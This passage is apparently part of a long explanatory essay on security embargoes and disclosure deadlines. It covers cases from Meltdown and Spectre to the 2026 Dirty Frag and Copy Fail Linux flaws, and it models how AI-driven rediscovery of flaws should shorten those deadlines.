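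Still, Manion judged the process "reasonably successful", though he criticised the companies for guarding too heavily against leaks. CERT/CC usually tells more vendors and other affected parties than Intel did. In thirty years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told privately.

This record may imply a much lower leak rate than the 1 in 10,000 per day used earlier. If, very roughly, 20,000 cases each involved one organisation for 45 days and five leaked, the daily rate would be 1 in 180,000 per organisation. At that rate, an embargo would have a 95% chance of lasting 180 days with 50 parties and a 99% chance with 10, so Intel would have gained very little by keeping the group small. But most of those cases were ordinary flaws that few outsiders were looking for. A flaw in nearly every computer is much more tempting to talk about, and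 Manion himself thought a case this large was unlikely to survive a long embargo.

He also admitted that telling governments is awkward. A company that sells worldwide has to decide which ones to tell, and trust them not to use the flaw in their own attacks. His own organisation works closely with the US government and coordinates disclosures, so it has an interest in being included. Even so, CERT/CC would have added little to a group of thousands, and it could have contacted vendors that Intel had missed. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the government's suppliers to report such flaws promptly. Thune preferred to avoid legislation, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures*.

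### What was ready on the day

Kees Cook, a Google engineer who works on the Linux kernel and knew about the flaws early, gave the best argument for the embargo. He pointed out that if the secret had come out in July 2017, there would have been no fixes for months. By 3 January, Google had protected most of its products, though some cloud customers still had work to do. Android phones with the latest update were protected, and both Apple's Macs and Linux had fixes for Meltdown. These fixes protected a very large number of people, including many who didn't have to do anything because their cloud provider had done the work.

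The response to Spectre went much worse than the response to Meltdown. Fortune reported that no patches for Spectre were available. In Linux, Gleixner counted three competing sets of patches, all broken. He described ten days of frenzy after publication, with poor documentation and hastily written code, and found them worse than all the earlier work on Meltdown.

The Spectre fixes failed partly because developers could not work on them in public. Cook explained that mentioning speculative execution would have given the secret away, and developers had no cover story for these patches. The Meltdown fix, by contrast, had months of open review, though it ended up revealing the embargo. More openness might not have been enough for Spectre, which was a harder problem and which the maintainers learned about only 13 days in advance. But the contrast suggests that secrecy can make a fix worse, at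 least in software whose quality depends on many people reading the code.

Commercial vendors also had trouble. Intel's updates to microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, made some machines unstable. One of Microsoft's updates stopped some AMD computers from starting. Microsoft's first Meltdown fix for Windows 7 let any user of a machine read kernel memory and take complete control, which left the machine less secure than it had been without the fix. The fixes also made busy servers noticeably slower. Manion blamed the faulty updates on the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, on lack of time. He advised operators of safety-critical systems not to install the fixes without significant testing, and doubted that individual users would gain much security from them.

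Six more days of embargo would not have changed most of this. The Linux maintainers would have had 19 days for Spectre instead of 13, but Corbet observed that people who had never heard of the flaws would still have had nothing ready on 9 January. The early end caused a bad week, but Intel's decisions about whom to tell, and who could talk to whom, did more harm. Manion told the Senate that fully resolving most of the flaws requires newly designed processors, so a longer embargo would not have finished the repair either.

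### What changed afterwards

The next major embargo covered L1TF, or Foreshadow, a related processor flaw that researchers and vendors disclosed on 14 August 2018. This time Intel told the Linux developers reasonably early and let everyone involved talk to each other. In *Handling of embargoed security issues*, Gleixner (2018) still complained about limited review and testing, but found the process workable compared with what he called the "Meltdown/Spectre mess". Kroah-Hartman agreed that Intel had improved. Others had improved too. Before another variant was disclosed that year, Arm gave affected partners about a month's notice and briefed the Department of Homeland Security.

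The Linux developers had set up their own encrypted mailing list for L1TF because they had no other practical way to discuss it. They later turned this into a formal process, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*. Anyone who finds a hardware flaw, including a chipmaker, writes to a small hardware security team. The team opens an encrypted list for that flaw and names the developers who should work on it.

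Companies would normally ask each of these developers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The Linux community is not a legal body and can't sign one, so it offers a memorandum of understanding instead. Developers promise to keep the secret. If someone breaks that promise, the team excludes them from the current case and future ones.

The process also addresses the isolation that Kroah-Hartman complained about. Whoever reports the flaw should list everyone else who knows or will need to know, so that the developers can contact them. If the developers need another expert, they tell the reporting company, and the expert can join unless the company objects within five working days. They don't have to wait for a company's lawyers to approve it. Debian and Oracle, which Intel left out in 2017, now each have a named contact who can advise on the process.

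The embargo should last no longer than it takes to develop and test the fixes, and the documentation discourages extending it to suit a conference talk. On the agreed date the developers publish the fixes to everyone at once, with no advance notice to favoured customers. This is fairer to companies like Joyent than the 2017 arrangement was, but they still get no time to prepare.

Linux developers still depend on the chipmaker to tell them about a flaw. Gleixner wrote in 2018 that an embargo works only if whoever controls the disclosure tells the developers in time, gives them all the information and lets them talk to each other. The Linux process makes this easier for a willing company, but it cannot force Intel to notify the team in June instead of October.

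## In what other ways do embargoes break?

Public changes to Linux revealed Meltdown, although no participant is known to have leaked it. The same thing happened to a much smaller secret in May 2026. Other embargoes have failed because someone inside the group acted too early or an outsider guessed correctly. A precaution against one of these failures can make another more likely.

### An outsider reads the fix

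Most people get Linux from a distributor such as Red Hat, Debian or Ubuntu, which packages some version of the kernel with other software and sends out updates. After the kernel's developers fix a flaw in the source code, which anyone can read, each distributor still has to build, test and ship new packages.

In late April 2026 Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, found a pair of flaws that he named Dirty Frag. Used together, they let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* reports that he told the kernel's maintainers privately on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the public mailing list for kernel networking. By 5 May a fix for one of the flaws was in the public source code. On 7 May Kim sent the details and his exploit to linux-distros, a private list for distributors, under an embargo until 12 May. His timeline,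 quoted in f33dm3bits's forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, includes the condition that he would publish too if a third party published an exploit first.

That happened the same day. Kim wrote that "an unrelated third party" had published the exploit, and he released his own account at the distributors' request.

A developer who goes by SiCk then objected to talk of a broken embargo. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," SiCk said in iTNews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) described reading the public fix after another developer remarked that it resembled Copy Fail, a flaw published the week before. SiCk worked out what the change was for and posted an exploit on 7 May, having had no contact with the distributors' list and not knowing about the 12 May date. The message does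 end with an apology to Kim.

These accounts are compatible. Kim did not accuse a member of the list of leaking, and SiCk vouches for only one of the exploits circulating then. They differ on whether there was still a secret to keep. Kim was protecting both flaws until 12 May, but the code that revealed one of them had been public for two days when the distributors' embargo began. Sam James (2026), a Gentoo developer, welcomed SiCk's correction partly because it showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. SiCk told iTNews that no AI was involved.

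The early end left distributors five fewer days to prepare. AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had patches out by 8 May, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon were still working on theirs, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*. The second flaw remained unpatched in the kernel's own code until 10 May. The danger was greatest on machines that strangers share, such as cloud servers, and much smaller on a home laptop with one user. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* reports that Microsoft had seen a few attacks by 8 May but could not tell whether they used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. Dirty Frag also had no CVE number when it came out, which made it harder for defenders to track. Tok (2026) warned in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability* that tools that look up flaws by number would miss it.

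In an analysis that Solar Designer (2026) posted to the oss-security mailing list, Kim said the fix of 5 May had accidentally opened a new flaw, which stayed open for about nine days. The group that published this flaw as Fragnesia claimed instead that it affected every version Dirty Frag did. Schaumann (2026) asked on the list which account was right, and whether the group had posted its exploit without warning anyone. He agreed that the usefulness of embargoes "is currently shrinking dramatically" but could not accept posting an exploit without warning.

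Kim told the distributors only after a fix was public, and Linux's rules encourage this order. The kernel's security team and the distributors' list have different deadlines and different requirements for finders. The kernel's documentation once suggested writing to both, which often caused confusion, according to Jiri Kosina of SUSE. It now discourages finders from ever reporting kernel flaws to the distributors' list.

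### The finder publishes before everyone has a patch

Theori, the security company that found Copy Fail, never told the distributors. Copy Fail also gives an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. Theori researcher Taeyang Lee had an idea about where such flaws might be, and the company's AI tool then searched the kernel's cryptographic code in about an hour. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*, Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March, the developers fixed it in the main source code on 1 April, and Theori published it with a working exploit on 29 April.

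Evidence from the week Theori published its Copy Fail exploit goes against the claim that the major Linux distributions had already released patches. Theori makes that claim on its website, where it says it held the exploit back for a month "while distros prepared patches". CyberScoop's *'Copy Fail' is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* also reported that the main distributors had patched. On the evening of publication, James pointed out that kernel branches older than 6.18, which many distributors ship, had no fix. Maintainers quoted in Tom's Hardware's *CISA flags actively exploited Copy Fail Linux kernel flaw enabling root takeover* said nobody had warned them. CERT/CC notified SUSE, Red Hat, Ubuntu and others on 6 May, a week after publication, according to its *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026).

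Theori seems to have misunderstood who would tell distributors about the flaw. Its chief executive, Brian Pak, said the company had given the kernel's security team a working exploit and learned only later that such details don't automatically reach distributors. The team doesn't warn distributors because it believes it would then have to warn everyone who uses Linux. James, who quoted Pak's remarks, was angrier with the kernel developers. He argued that they had known from the start how serious the flaw was, yet had put little in their public record of it to show distributors that it was urgent.

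Debian had an update ready on the evening of 30 April, about a day after publication, but other users waited longer. By then there were already reports of attacks, according to UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability Copy Fail* (2026), and CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May.

This looks avoidable. The distributors' list accepts embargoes of up to 14 days, so Theori could have written to it on 15 April and still published on the 29th. Telling more people would have added some risk of a leak, but the fix had been public for two weeks by then, and Debian's quick work suggests 14 days would have been plenty. Pak and his colleague Andrew Wesie later discussed the episode on a podcast, Wilson (2026), *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*, whose summary says that "mistakes were made and lessons learned".

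Copy Fail's fix was public for four weeks, and nobody is known to have recognised it. Dirty Frag's went unrecognised for only two days. The main reason is probably that people had by then learned from Copy Fail what to look for. Kim, at least, went looking for similar flaws because of Lee's work.

### A partner told early may have leaked

Microsoft gives some security companies advance details of its patches through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, so that their products can detect attacks from the day a flaw becomes public. In July 2025 the programme came under suspicion over SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation.

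A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May, and Microsoft planned to patch the flaws on 8 July. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, told Reuters that Microsoft had notified members of the programme on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft later dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July, the day before the patches. The patches were incomplete, and attackers got around them and broke into hundreds of servers before Microsoft finished releasing better ones on 21 July. Organisations that ran their own SharePoint servers were therefore exposed for two weeks, and for most of that time installing every available update would still have left them vulnerable.

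Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China. Childs thought the most likely explanation for the timing was that someone in the programme had misused the notices. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating this possibility. In August, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped sending demonstration code to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government.

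None of this establishes a leak. The dates are consistent with one, but also with an attacker who found the flaws independently or learned of the contest entry some other way. Microsoft might have adopted its new restrictions as a precaution even if its investigation had found nothing. The mass attacks later in July are even weaker evidence, because by then anyone could study the first patches.

The evidence from 2012 is firmer. Confidential demonstration code for a flaw in Windows appeared on a Chinese website, and Microsoft expelled a Chinese member of the programme, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft still kept the programme, presumably because the other members' customers gained from it.

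### One member patches ahead of the rest

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven, found that an attacker within range of a Wi-Fi network could defeat much of its encryption. The attack, called KRACK, exploited a weakness in the Wi-Fi standard, so it affected nearly every phone, laptop and router. On 15 July Vanhoef told OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its attention to security. At the time he expected to publish around the end of August.

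Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, complained that volunteers find it discouraging to write a fix and then withhold it for a month. Vanhoef agreed that OpenBSD could patch without saying what the patch was for, which it did on 30 August. But by then Vanhoef had realised how many products were affected and had brought in CERT/CC, which sent a broad notice to vendors on 28 August. Publication moved to 16 October.

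For 47 days, anyone who compared OpenBSD's old and new code could have found a flaw that most of the world's Wi-Fi devices still had. There is no sign that anyone did. Vanhoef nevertheless called his decision a mistake in hindsight and said OpenBSD would hear about future flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

That seems harsh on OpenBSD, which had the finder's permission and protected its own users promptly. The compromise was reasonable for an embargo with a few days left, and became risky only when the date moved. Still, any finder can penalize a vendor with later notice, even without a contract, and vendors that want early warnings have a reason to avoid that penalty.

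### Experts guess the rest

Dan Kaminsky tried to let everyone patch a flaw without revealing what it was. Early in 2008 he found a way to corrupt the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as a bank's web address into the numbers that computers use. An attacker could send people who typed the right address to the wrong machine. Engineers from the main suppliers of DNS software met at Microsoft in March and released patches together on 8 July.

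The patches made DNS servers harder to deceive in general, so reading them did not directly reveal Kaminsky's method. He planned to explain it at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August, giving network operators 29 days to install the patches. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until then.

On 21 July one of them, Thomas Dullien, published a nearly correct guess. Matasano, a security company that Kaminsky had briefed, then posted a full explanation on its blog, apparently by accident. Matasano soon removed the post, but other people had copied it, and public attack tools followed within two days. Operators had 13 days before the details became public, instead of the planned 29.

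Those 13 days gave operators time to patch. Kaminsky ran a website where visitors could test their own DNS server, and he said the share found vulnerable fell from 86% in the first days to 52% soon after the details came out. The true share was probably higher, because people who test their servers are likely to be more careful than average. The servers that were still vulnerable now faced attackers who knew the method.

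Asking experts not to guess the flaw was optimistic, because they knew which system was affected, that the flaw was serious, and that every major supplier had changed the same behaviour at once. Project Zero's early notices give people much less to guess from.

### Laws that add recipients

An embargo's members normally decide whom to include, but some governments now require companies to report flaws to the state. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Its rules also restrict publication before a fix exists and forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. On its face, this ban stops a researcher in China from asking CERT/CC to coordinate a case.

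In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging library used in a great deal of business software, to the foundation that maintains it. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, but the ministry suspended its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud on security information for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

Critics fear that Chinese intelligence agencies use the vulnerability reports for attacks. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, traces routes by which the reports could reach China's Ministry of State Security. That doesn't prove the ministry uses them, and nobody has publicly tied a particular attack to a particular report. But a foreign vendor that tells a supplier in China about an undisclosed vulnerability has to assume that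 the government may learn of it within days.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed a narrower duty since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other member states where the product is sold, though it may delay this on security grounds.

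In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security experts objected that the law would create a store of unfixed flaws that governments could misuse or hackers could steal. The limit to flaws already under attack answers much of this objection, since at least one attacker already knows each such flaw. The leak model used earlier for Meltdown gives a rough estimate of the remaining risk. At the same made-up daily leak rate of 1 in 10,000 per recipient, a flaw known to ten vendors has a 99.3% chance of staying secret for seven days. Adding ENISA and 27 national teams lowers this to 97.4%. If the law covered every flaw and the secret had to last 90 days, the extra recipients would lower the chance from 91% to 71%.

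### Parties, time and the number of flaws

Each added party makes leaks and early patches more likely, and reporting laws can add parties that nobody in the embargo chose. Keeping the group small helps only against these failures. A shorter list of distributors would have made no difference with Dirty Frag, because SiCk was never in the group that knew about it. Copy Fail went wrong because too few people knew about it.

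Nearly all of these failures become more likely with time, but the period that matters isn't always the length of the embargo. The risk of a guess like Dullien's starts when experts hear that there is something to find. For KRACK and Dirty Frag, the risk started when a fix became visible and lasted until everyone else had one. Linux developers could shorten this period by warning distributors before the fix goes public, but more people would then have to keep the secret for longer.

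The more embargoes there are, the more likely it is that at least one will break, even if each is quite safe. If every embargo has a 95% chance of holding and the outcomes are independent, someone running 50 of them has only about an 8% chance that all will hold. With 1,000, about 50 should fail. In practice the outcomes are not independent, since publishing Copy Fail helped people recognise Dirty Frag. A large number of fixes makes each one harder to notice, which may have helped protect Copy Fail, but it also makes the urgent ones harder for distributors to spot. Linux's security lists now receive between five and ten valid reports a day, according to InfoQ.

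Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, told developers in April that he was tempted to stop using embargoes for flaws found with AI language models, because others could presumably find them just as easily. Greg Kroah-Hartman has seen different groups report the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Another developer, Greg Dahlman, doubted that dropping or shortening embargoes would solve the problem. He argued, according to iTNews, that AI has greatly reduced the cost of finding flaws but has not reduced the cost or time of patching them by as much.

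## How long should a flaw stay secret when AI can find it again?

If two honest teams can report the same kernel flaw within days of each other, an attacker may well have found it in the same week. While the flaw stays secret, the attacker can use it against people who don't know they are in danger. Publishing before a fix exists warns those people, but it also reveals the flaw to every other attacker. The best publication date therefore depends heavily on how quickly attackers find the flaw themselves, as a small model shows.

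### When waiting costs more than publishing

In the image library example, we can ask what happens if the maintainer still has no patch on day *T* after the report. Hostile parties find the flaw at a rate of *r* per day, so the chance that at least one has found it by day *T* is 1 − exp(−*rT*). Once one has found it, attacks cause users a loss of *a* per day until the researcher publishes and users can protect themselves, for instance by switching off image previews. Each day, there is a chance *m* that the maintainer produces a patch. If the researcher publishes without a patch, users suffer a one-off loss *B* from criminals who learn of the flaw that way.

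Now compare publishing today with waiting until tomorrow. Waiting costs *a* if an attacker already has the flaw, so on average it costs *a*(1 − exp(−*rT*)). Waiting also brings a chance *m* that the patch arrives and nobody ever suffers the loss *B*, which is worth *mB*. The researcher should publish once the cost is larger than the gain:

*a*(1 − exp(−*rT*)) > *mB*

The left side starts at zero and keeps growing while the right side stays the same, so once publishing is the better choice it remains so. The two sides are equal on day

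*T* = −ln(1 − *mB*/*a*) / *r*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *mB* is as large as *a* or larger, that day never comes, and the researcher should wait for the patch however long it takes.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *a* is 1, so that harm is counted in days of attack. Suppose also that *B* is 10, so that publishing an unfixed flaw does as much harm as ten days of secret attacks, and that *m* is 1/60, so that a patch takes sixty days on average. Then *mB* is 1/6, and the researcher should publish when the chance that an attacker has the flaw reaches one in six. If hostile parties find 5.7% of secret flaws within a year, the chance reaches that level after about 1,130 days. If *r* is 0.005 a day, it does so after about 36 days.

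The table gives the average total harm per flaw, in days of attack, under several deadlines. The total includes attacks made while the flaw is secret and the harm from publishing flaws that are still unpatched at the deadline.

| Deadline | 5.7% found again in a year | 0.5% found again each day |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 30 days | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| 60 days | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| 90 days | 2.5 | 9.3 |
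| No deadline | 0.6 | 13.8 |

At the lower rate, a deadline only does harm, because practically every flaw has a patch long before day 1,130 and the researcher can wait for it. At the higher rate, waiting without a deadline is the worst choice in the table, even worse than publishing at once. The best deadline is day 36, but 54% of flaws would still have no patch by then.

The best deadline depends heavily on *B*. At the higher rate of rediscovery, it is about 10 days if *B* is 3 and 139 days if *B* is 30. Google Project Zero has long treated the harm from publishing as small, partly because a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline and partly because attackers who use a published flaw run a growing risk of detection. Its case also rested on the work an attacker must do to turn a report into a practical attack. If AI now does much of that work, *B* rises, which favors longer deadlines.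 AI also speeds up rediscovery, which favors shorter ones, so shortening deadlines is justified only if rediscovery has grown faster than the harm from publishing.

An average of sixty days is at least realistic. On 3 November, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public table of the team's reports, listed 57 reports from 2026 as closed, after an average of 48 days. That average makes vendors look faster than they are, because 50 other reports were still open. If we include the days those reports had already waited, vendors closed one report for every 94 days of waiting. Setting *m* to 94 days lowers the best deadline at the higher rate of rediscovery from 36 days to about 22.

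So a slow vendor gets less time than a fast one under the model, because each extra day of waiting is less likely to bring a patch. This makes sense only if the vendor's pace doesn't depend on what the researcher does.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a deadline never makes a patch arrive sooner, though that is largely why deadlines exist. The effect of deadlines on patching is central to Arora, Telang and Xu's "Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure", in which a shorter secret period brings the patch forward, sometimes to the day the flaw is published. They also found a case for shortening the period further when some users can protect themselves without a patch.

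Adding this pressure to the small model changes which policy does best, even when rediscovery is rare. Suppose vendors take 180 days on average to fix a flaw without a deadline, and 60 days with a ninety-day deadline. At the lower rate of rediscovery, the deadline reduces the average harm from 5.1 days of attack to 2.5. A deadline can therefore be worth having even when attackers hardly ever find the same flaw, as long as it makes vendors work faster.

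This is probably the better defence of the ninety days that Project Zero chose in 2014. With the same values of *a*, *B* and *m*, rediscovery alone would give ninety days only if hostile parties found about half of all secret flaws within a year. Research from that decade found much lower rates.

### Two estimates from 2017

In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had developed and kept for use. Over a year, outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws these exploits used.

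In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicates among more than 4,300 flaws, mostly from browser and Android records. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently at least twice within a year. In the model, that rate shortens the best deadline from 1,130 days to between 300 and 410.

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that skilled developers had picked because they were useful in attacks and likely to last. Such flaws may be harder to find than most, and the study could also miss a second finder who kept quiet. Herr and his colleagues studied software that crowds of researchers search for flaws to earn rewards. Duplicate finds should be common there, so their rediscovery rate is probably too high for a library that hardly anyone examines.

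A finder with a deadline needs to know how often attackers find flaws that honest people have already reported. Neither study measured quite that. RAND's data show how often outsiders find flaws that attackers hold, and the two rates may differ.

### The same flaw on the same day

In 2026, open-source maintainers began reporting rates of duplication far above either estimate. According to new Linux kernel documentation, several researchers find the same bugs with AI at once, "often on the same day". When Linus Torvalds announced the documentation on 17 May, he complained that duplicates had made the kernel's private security list almost unmanageable. He concluded that "AI-detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret" (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, 2026). He argued that handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time and causes even more duplicates, because the reporters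 cannot see each other's reports. He asked people who find bugs with AI to write a patch as well.

In the model, this is like starting with some chance that an attacker already has the flaw on the day of the report. If that chance is above one in six, the best deadline is zero. The kernel's developers also lose less than most vendors by working in public, because they often merge a fix within days, and anyone can read it then.

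Other maintainers had been discussing the same question since April, when Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to give up embargoes for such flaws. In the same message, which Walton (2026) quotes in full in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley also worried that chatbots could leak embargoed flaws. Maintainers use chatbots to write patches and advisories, and he believed that chatbot companies train their models on what users type. A model might then help strangers find a flaw that a maintainer had described to it in confidence. He asked whether short embargoes would limit this risk, since retraining takes time, and suggested that maintainers handle embargoed flaws without AI. He gave no example of a flaw leaking this way.

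Jacob Bachmeyer went further than Stanley and advised treating every flaw found with a language model as already public. Clemens Lang supported him, saying that independent groups using such models had reported the same flaws to his project during the embargo. In the same exchange, Kroah-Hartman also reported duplicates within days (Greg KH, 2026). Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, added that the developers of three widely used DNS servers seemed to agree with the kernel's new position.

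Large companies see duplicates too. Google's *Expanding Transparency*, a post about the company's bug bounty programme, reports fifteen times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but Google doesn't give the total number of reports alongside that figure. The total matters because, if finders pick at random from the same pool of flaws, the number of duplicates grows roughly with the square of the number of reports, as long as duplicates are still a small share. Four times as many reports would then produce about sixteen times as many duplicates, even if any two finders were no more likely than before to find the same flaw.

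### Honest finders and attackers

All of these duplicates come from people who reported what they found. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free, and the shop told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, he then asked, if ten honest researchers find a flaw, how many others find it and keep quiet.

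In the model, the best deadline depends heavily on the ratio of hostile to honest finders. Ten reports in six weeks is about one every four days. If there is one hostile finder for every fifty honest ones, the rate of hostile discovery is roughly 0.005 a day, and the best deadline is about 38 days. If there is one for every thousand, the best deadline is more than two years. We can't learn this ratio by counting honest reports more carefully. Anand's case is also extreme, which is why he described it.

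Duplicate reports from honest finders may overstate the danger. Most of the bugs reported to the kernel's security team are ordinary bugs mistaken for security flaws, according to the new documentation, and an attacker has no use for those. Bug hunters also concentrate on software that pays rewards, and often run the same tools on it. Attackers want a way into a particular target, and may search code that honest finders ignore. Duplicate reports can therefore understate the danger too, because a criminal could have searched a library that has none.

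Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* gives some idea of how often different searchers find the same flaws. It compared two Google tools on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of test inputs until one breaks something, and Big Sleep uses a language model. Over six months, Big Sleep found 45 flaws and Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap. That method tends to miss some of the overlap, so the team also tested whether each tool could have found flaws reported since 2023, and estimated the overlap at roughly 60%.

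Even at 60%, there were many flaws that only one of the tools could find. This is a reason not to treat every AI-found flaw as public, at least if attackers use other methods. Two people using the same model should find more of the same flaws. The kernel's developers worry about this case, but the experiment did not test it.

Duplicate reports are also more common when something already points to the flaw. In 2026, a Project Zero researcher was one of fifteen people who reported a Windows flaw that remained after Microsoft incompletely fixed an earlier one. All fifteen could have started from that fix. Attackers can read a fix too, so they are likely to be among the people who rediscover this kind of flaw. They have no such starting point for a new flaw in code that has drawn little attention.

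There is strong evidence that AI has made rediscovery more common among honest finders. It is reasonable to expect the same among attackers, who can use many of the same tools. But the size of that increase is a guess, so a finder who sets a deadline in 2026 has very little evidence for choosing a value of *r*.

### Two shorter deadlines

In November 2026, two of the best-known finders chose much shorter periods. Project Zero announced on 13 November that it would drop its 90+30 rule and publish a flaw's details a fixed number of days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. On 16 November, Anthropic announced new limits for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* set out the terms.

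| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest |
| Extra time | None, apart from rare hardware cases | 14 days on request, if the maintainer is making progress |
| After a patch | Full details still come out on the deadline | Usually 30 more days before full technical details |
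| Flaws already under attack | A separate Google policy | 7 days, and 7 more on request |
| Effect of severity | None | Sets the deadline, usually on the maintainer's assessment |

Project Zero and Anthropic both gave rediscovery as a reason. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero wrote that "a vulnerability reported today presents a much higher immediate risk to users" than one reported a year earlier. Anthropic said that older policies, including its own, had assumed that people fix flaws at human speed and rarely find the same one twice, and that neither assumption still held. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as saying that its own programme is seeing a higher rate of rediscovery as models improve.

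With the earlier values for *a*, *B* and *m*, rediscovery alone would justify a thirty-day deadline only if hostile parties found nearly nine in ten secret flaws within a year. The new deadlines make more sense if they also speed up repairs, and Anthropic pointed out that models can now help write the fixes. If a thirty-day deadline cut the average repair time from 60 days to 30, the average harm at the higher rate of rediscovery would fall from 7.6 days of attack to 4.8.

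Project Zero's second reason concerns the thirty days it used to wait after a patch before publishing the details. Attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the team assumes that exploitation can begin the day a patch is released. It calls this assumption "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior" and worries that withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anand's experience supports the assumption. He used a language model to turn the published fixes for React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, into a working exploit in thirty minutes, a job that used to take experts days.

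Anthropic cut the same wait from 45 days to 30, but kept it to give downstream users time to install the fix. If patches reveal flaws within an hour, those 30 days protect the hospital only from attackers who can't or won't study patches. Such attackers exist, but AI is likely to reduce their number. Publishing the details promptly would at least help the hospital's staff test the patch and look for attacks.

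For now, the change shortens the time between patch and publication only for vendors that patch late. If a vendor patches on day 20, the details now come out on day 90 instead of day 50. A vendor that patches on day 85 gets 5 days before publication instead of 30. From 2028, even a vendor that patches on day 20 will get only 10 days.

Project Zero's remaining reason is its own workload. It finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and rules that require negotiation are "quickly becoming unmanageable", Silvanovich wrote. The team often went back and forth with a vendor several times before they agreed that a flaw was fixed. Vendors have also begun to protect users without a patch, for instance by temporarily switching off the affected code, which makes it even harder to judge whether a flaw is fixed. Project Zero will still record whether vendors have fixed each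 flaw, but this will no longer affect the date.

Project Zero also gave up its grace period, a useful exception, because it can no longer handle the requests. The risk to users does not explain the change. The model assumes that nobody knows when the patch will come, but when a vendor can name a date within two weeks, waiting is usually better for users. Even on day 90 at the higher rate of rediscovery, waiting fourteen more days leads to about 5.4 days of attack on average, compared with 10 for publishing. On day 30, when Anthropic would grant its extension, waiting leads to only about 2.4. Both comparisons assume that the vendor delivers the patch when promised.

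### Should a dangerous flaw have a shorter deadline?

Anthropic gives the most serious flaws fifteen days less than the others. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Project Zero rejects this approach, arguing that a severe flaw does users more harm but that attackers are no more likely to find it than a minor one.

In the model, a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of every hospital workstation, does more harm on each day of secret attacks and also more harm if it is published without a patch. If *a* and *B* both double, the best date stays the same. Severity should shorten the deadline only if it increases the harm from secret attacks proportionally more than the harm from publishing. This could happen if attackers focus on serious flaws, exploiting them soon after finding them and perhaps never exploiting minor ones.

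Project Zero can also hold its position more easily than Anthropic could, because it reports only flaws it considers serious. Anthropic reports a wider range and needs a way to tell maintainers what to fix first. But it usually accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, so a maintainer who wants 45 days has a reason to call a flaw moderate. Project Zero ignores the vendor's rating when it sets the date, which removes that incentive.

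### Can maintainers go any faster?

Before setting the schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They mainly feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their repair process. They also warned that a harsh deadline might push them to fix Project Zero's flaws ahead of more severe ones reported by others, and that vendors with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. The gradual reduction to thirty days partly addresses the first fear. It does little about the order of repairs, and a deadline that ignores severity probably makes that problem worse.

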